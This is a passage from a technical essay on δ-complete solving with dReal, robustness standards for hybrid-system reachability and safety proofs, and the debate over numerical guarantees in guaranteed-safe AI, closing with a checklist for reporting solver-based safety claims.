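A user can get that guarantee by writing the perturbation into the formula. Suppose the ball's rebound speed may differ from 90% of its impact speed by up to 0.05 metres per second. The user replaces the reset equation with this range and asks again whether the ball can reach 4.1 metres. The ball rises to at most 4.096 metres, so with a small enough δ dReach must return "safe", and that result covers every rebound in the range. With a tolerance of 0.06 metres per second, the ball can reach 4.105 metres and the system is unsafe. In this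 form the physical tolerance is part of the theorem, and δ only affects whether the solver can prove it.

### What δ loosens, and in which units

Gao and colleagues call their perturbations "purely syntactic", meaning that they apply to the description of the system and not to its trajectories. They prove that every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the weakened one. The trajectories that the weakening adds depend on how the user wrote the description.

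The physical error that δ allows depends partly on the units. The quadcopter benchmarks use δ = 0.01 for all constraints, which involve positions, angles and rotation speeds. If positions are in metres and angles in radians, this allows errors of one centimetre and about 0.6 degrees. If the user switches the positions to millimetres, δ = 0.01 allows an error of only a hundredth of a millimetre for the same quadcopter.

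Scaling each constraint can correct this. Multiplying an equation by δ divided by its accepted error makes δ match that error. If δ is 0.001 and the engineer accepts errors of 0.01 metres in a height equation and 0.1 metres per second in a velocity equation, the factors are 0.1 and 0.01. As the car example showed, the encoding of a network also changes what δ loosens. One scaling factor per equation cannot fully correct for that, because later layers magnify the errors of earlier ones.

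A certificate may have no accepted error for δ to match, because the condition that a Lyapunov function decreases is a step in a proof, not a physical measurement. Gao and colleagues make a similar point in the 2012 paper, where they write that one-sided errors are "not directly useful" in theorem proving and advise treating δ-sat there as a reason to try a smaller δ. Lyapunov checks are closer to theorem proving than to testing a machine against disturbances, so this advice fits them better than the argument about fragile systems.

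A δ-sat answer also does not necessarily mean that the system is unsafe. The returned point may satisfy the weakened formula but not the original. Even if the point is a real counterexample, it may show only that the certificate fails, as happened with the first candidate W for the one-neuron car.

These objections matter differently for different answers:

- For an unsat answer, they do not affect the claim. Multiplying a constraint by 1,000 leaves its solutions unchanged, so a correct unsat holds for both versions. Scaling and encoding only affect whether the solver reaches unsat, and how long it takes.
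- For a δ-sat answer that reports a failure, they affect the claim directly. Until someone evaluates the original constraints at the returned point, the user has a suspicion and not a bug.
- For a δ-sat answer that reports a success, as in Case 3, they affect the safety claim itself, because δ is then part of the guarantee.

There is also the indirect effect described in Case 4, that spurious counterexamples can lead a user to ask a weaker question.

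### Exact answers to robust questions

Franek and colleagues define a different standard, in which the solver answers only the original question. The distance between two sentences that differ only in their functions is the largest difference between corresponding functions anywhere in the box. A sentence is robust if all sentences within some positive distance of it have the same truth value. For example, "sin x = 0 for some x in [−1, 1]" is robustly true. "sin x = 1 for some x in [1, 2]" is true but not robust, because changing the equation to sin x = 1.001 makes it false.

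A class of sentences is quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer for every robust sentence in it. On the other sentences, the algorithm may run forever but must not give a wrong answer. One such algorithm checks the sentence at a resolution r and returns "true", "false" or "undecided". If the result is "undecided", it halves r and tries again. If it stops, the user learns that the sentence is robust as well as whether it is true.

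A δ-complete procedure fixes δ in advance and always stops, but a δ-sat answer may hold only for a nearby sentence. A quasi-decision procedure gives answers about the original sentence, but it may run forever, and the user cannot tell whether a long run will ever end.

The two approaches are closer for safety queries than this suggests. Suppose a query contains only equations and non-strict inequalities (≥ or ≤), and its variables range over a closed, bounded box. If the query has no solution, every point in the box violates it by some positive amount. This amount varies continuously over the box, so it has a positive minimum m. The δ-weakened query then has no solution for any δ below m, and dReal must return unsat. The Case 4 query has this form because it excludes the ball with a non-strict inequality. For any valid V, some δ is therefore small enough for a proof, though nobody knows in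 advance how small. The guarantee fails for strict inequalities and for conditions like x ≠ 0, which caused the ties in earlier sections.

For a single inequality g(x) ≥ 0, a user can build a quasi-decision procedure from dReal by asking two questions at each δ:

1. Does any x satisfy g(x) ≥ 0? If the answer is unsat, there is no violation.
2. Does any x satisfy g(x) ≥ 2δ? If the answer is δ-sat, the returned point satisfies g(x) ≥ δ, so it is a real violation.

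If neither question settles the matter, the user halves δ. Suppose the user starts at δ = 0.001 on the two-neuron network, whose maximum is about 0.92423. If the limit is 0.925, the solver must return unsat on the first question by the second round. It must find a real violation on the second question by the fifth round if the limit is 0.924. The procedure would run forever only if the limit exactly equaled the maximum.

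Equations are harder, because confirming a solution requires more than a point that nearly fits. Franek and colleagues prove that their result does not extend to all systems with more variables than equations, at least for algorithms that can only evaluate the functions on boxes. *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations* (2014) shows that, for polynomial equations and inequalities with all variables in [−1, 1], no algorithm can decide whether a solution survives every perturbation of a given size. Robustness therefore does not always make a problem easier, since Tarski's theorem makes the exact question of whether a solution exists decidable for polynomials.

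Franek and colleagues present their algorithm only as a means of proof and do not claim it is efficient. Checking a network today would still require a solver like dReal.

### Robust proofs for hybrid systems

For dynamical systems, Blanc and Bournez (2023) connect the two standards in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*. They start from the known idea that reachability becomes decidable if infinitesimal perturbations leave it unchanged, and prove that a system is robust in this sense exactly when each reachability statement is either true, or false by some positive distance. They also show that if a system tolerates perturbations whose size can be written with polynomially many digits, its reachability problem is in PSPACE.

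Two results from 2026 replace the numerical tolerance with proofs. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* requires users to write what they want to prove with strict inequalities and what they assume with non-strict ones. For example, a controller in a reachability claim may test whether x lies strictly between v − 0.1 and v + 0.1, but not whether x equals v exactly. The main theorem is that every true claim in this form has a proof in the paper's calculus. The claims can state that a system reaches its target after any amount of time and any number of loop iterations.

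The theorem is narrower for safety claims, allowing no loops and requiring the motion to stay within fixed bounds of space and time. With loops, a safety claim could encode a statement about all natural numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

The theorem requires polynomial equations, so it does not apply directly to tanh or sigmoid networks. But Verisig translates a sigmoid neuron into a polynomial differential equation. This suggests that the theorem also covers sigmoid controllers over a fixed number of control steps, though a complete proof system does not guarantee that proofs are short or quick to find.

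*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) deals with systems that start on the boundary of the unsafe set. Consider a body that starts at rest at x = 0 and accelerates forward at a rate of 1, so that x = t²/2. The claim that x never becomes negative in the first unit of time is true. But for every δ, the δ-weakened query for a violation has a solution at t = 0, so a δ-complete solver may return δ-sat.

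A constant error ε in the velocity would make this body unsafe, because x = t²/2 − εt is negative until t = 2ε. But the body stays safe if the error grows with time and is at most t/4. Platzer and Qian's definition of robustness accepts such systems because the starting states only have to be safe, while all later states have to lie strictly inside the safe set. They prove that an algorithm can find a symbolic proof of safety for every robustly safe system with polynomial equations, bounded sets and a time limit. The proof uses exact algebra near the start, after which numerical approximation is accurate enough.

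Proving safety without a margin at the boundary is useful for controllers that run in a loop. Platzer and Qian describe a cart that has to stay between −2 and 2 and turns around when it gets too close to either end. The proof that the loop is safe forever shows that each round starts and ends in the safe range. A round can start at x = −2 with the cart moving inward. A method that requires some distance from the boundary at the start of every round would reject this proof, although the cart is safe.

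They also give a version with a tolerance. For any chosen perturbation, which may vary over time, an algorithm either returns a proof of robust safety or correctly reports that the system is not safe under that perturbation. As with dReal, a finding of safety is exact, but here it comes with a proof that others can check.

### Numerical guarantees in the debate about guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework requires a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In the car example, the steering equations are the world model, the unsafe set defines the safety specification, and dReal is the verifier.

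"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 covers sound upper bounds on the probability of failure, including proofs that this probability is zero relative to the world model. An unsat answer would belong at level 9 if the solver is correct. The paper also calls for proof certificates that others can audit, and notes that a checker can be a few hundred lines of code. dReal 4 does not meet this standard because it has no option for producing a proof.

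Any doubt about the world model also applies to their guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the real system stays safe, whatever the value of δ.

The critics focus on the same weakness. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that models of the physical world, and data about its current state, are too inexact to support strong guarantees. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dickson would find it more reasonable to use formal models for "very rough estimates of tolerances or failure rates". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes formally verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

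The reply to the critics distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. Its range must be wide enough to contain what really happens, and an interval solver treats rounding the same way. The reply also recommends monitors that compare the running system with the model and switch to a cautious backup when the two differ. One of its examples is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but the simulator has no certified error bound, so a proof based on it would not carry over to the real table.

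One commenter on the reply calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible for non-trivial systems, and adds that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. A monitor can still help, because the guarantee is conditional. For the car, it could check the speed and the delay, which the proof assumes and dReal cannot test. The objection about feasibility is harder to answer. The certificates in the cases mostly concern systems with two to six variables and textbook equations, and they do not show that anyone could write an adequate model of a system that deals with people. In the comments on Dickson's essay, a defender of the approach answers that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. This can work for small controllers, as several groups have shown by choosing the form of their networks to make the proofs easier.

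### What a claim based on dReal should disclose

A reader can judge a dReal result only if the report on it includes the following:

- the formula as the solver received it, with units, scaling and the way the network is written, preferably as a file
- the ranges of all variables, every excluded region, and the argument that covers each exclusion
- any condition that the authors relaxed, and by how much
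- for a stability claim, the level set and the query that places it inside the checked region
- which answer each conclusion rests on, and for every δ-sat the value of δ and the result of testing the point in the original constraints
- the number of queries that timed out or stayed undecided
- the margin, expressed as a physical error that it can absorb
- the versions of dReal and its libraries, the options, and any independent check
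- the assumptions about the machine, including rounding, delay and sensor error

For the one-neuron car in Case 2, the main claim could be short. If dReal returned unsat on all three queries, it might read:

For the equations ḋ = sin θ and θ̇ = −tanh(0.5d + 2θ), every trajectory that starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16 keeps |d| below 2.13 at all later times. The certificate is W = d² + 2dθ + 3θ² with level 3. Outside the initial set, W falls at a rate of more than 0.1 wherever |d| ≤ 5 and |θ| ≤ π/2. This margin covers a steering error of up to 0.005 or a delay of up to 0.002 time units, but not both maximums at once. The proof does not cover bends in the path or changes in speed.

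The statement does not need to mention δ, because all three answers are unsat.
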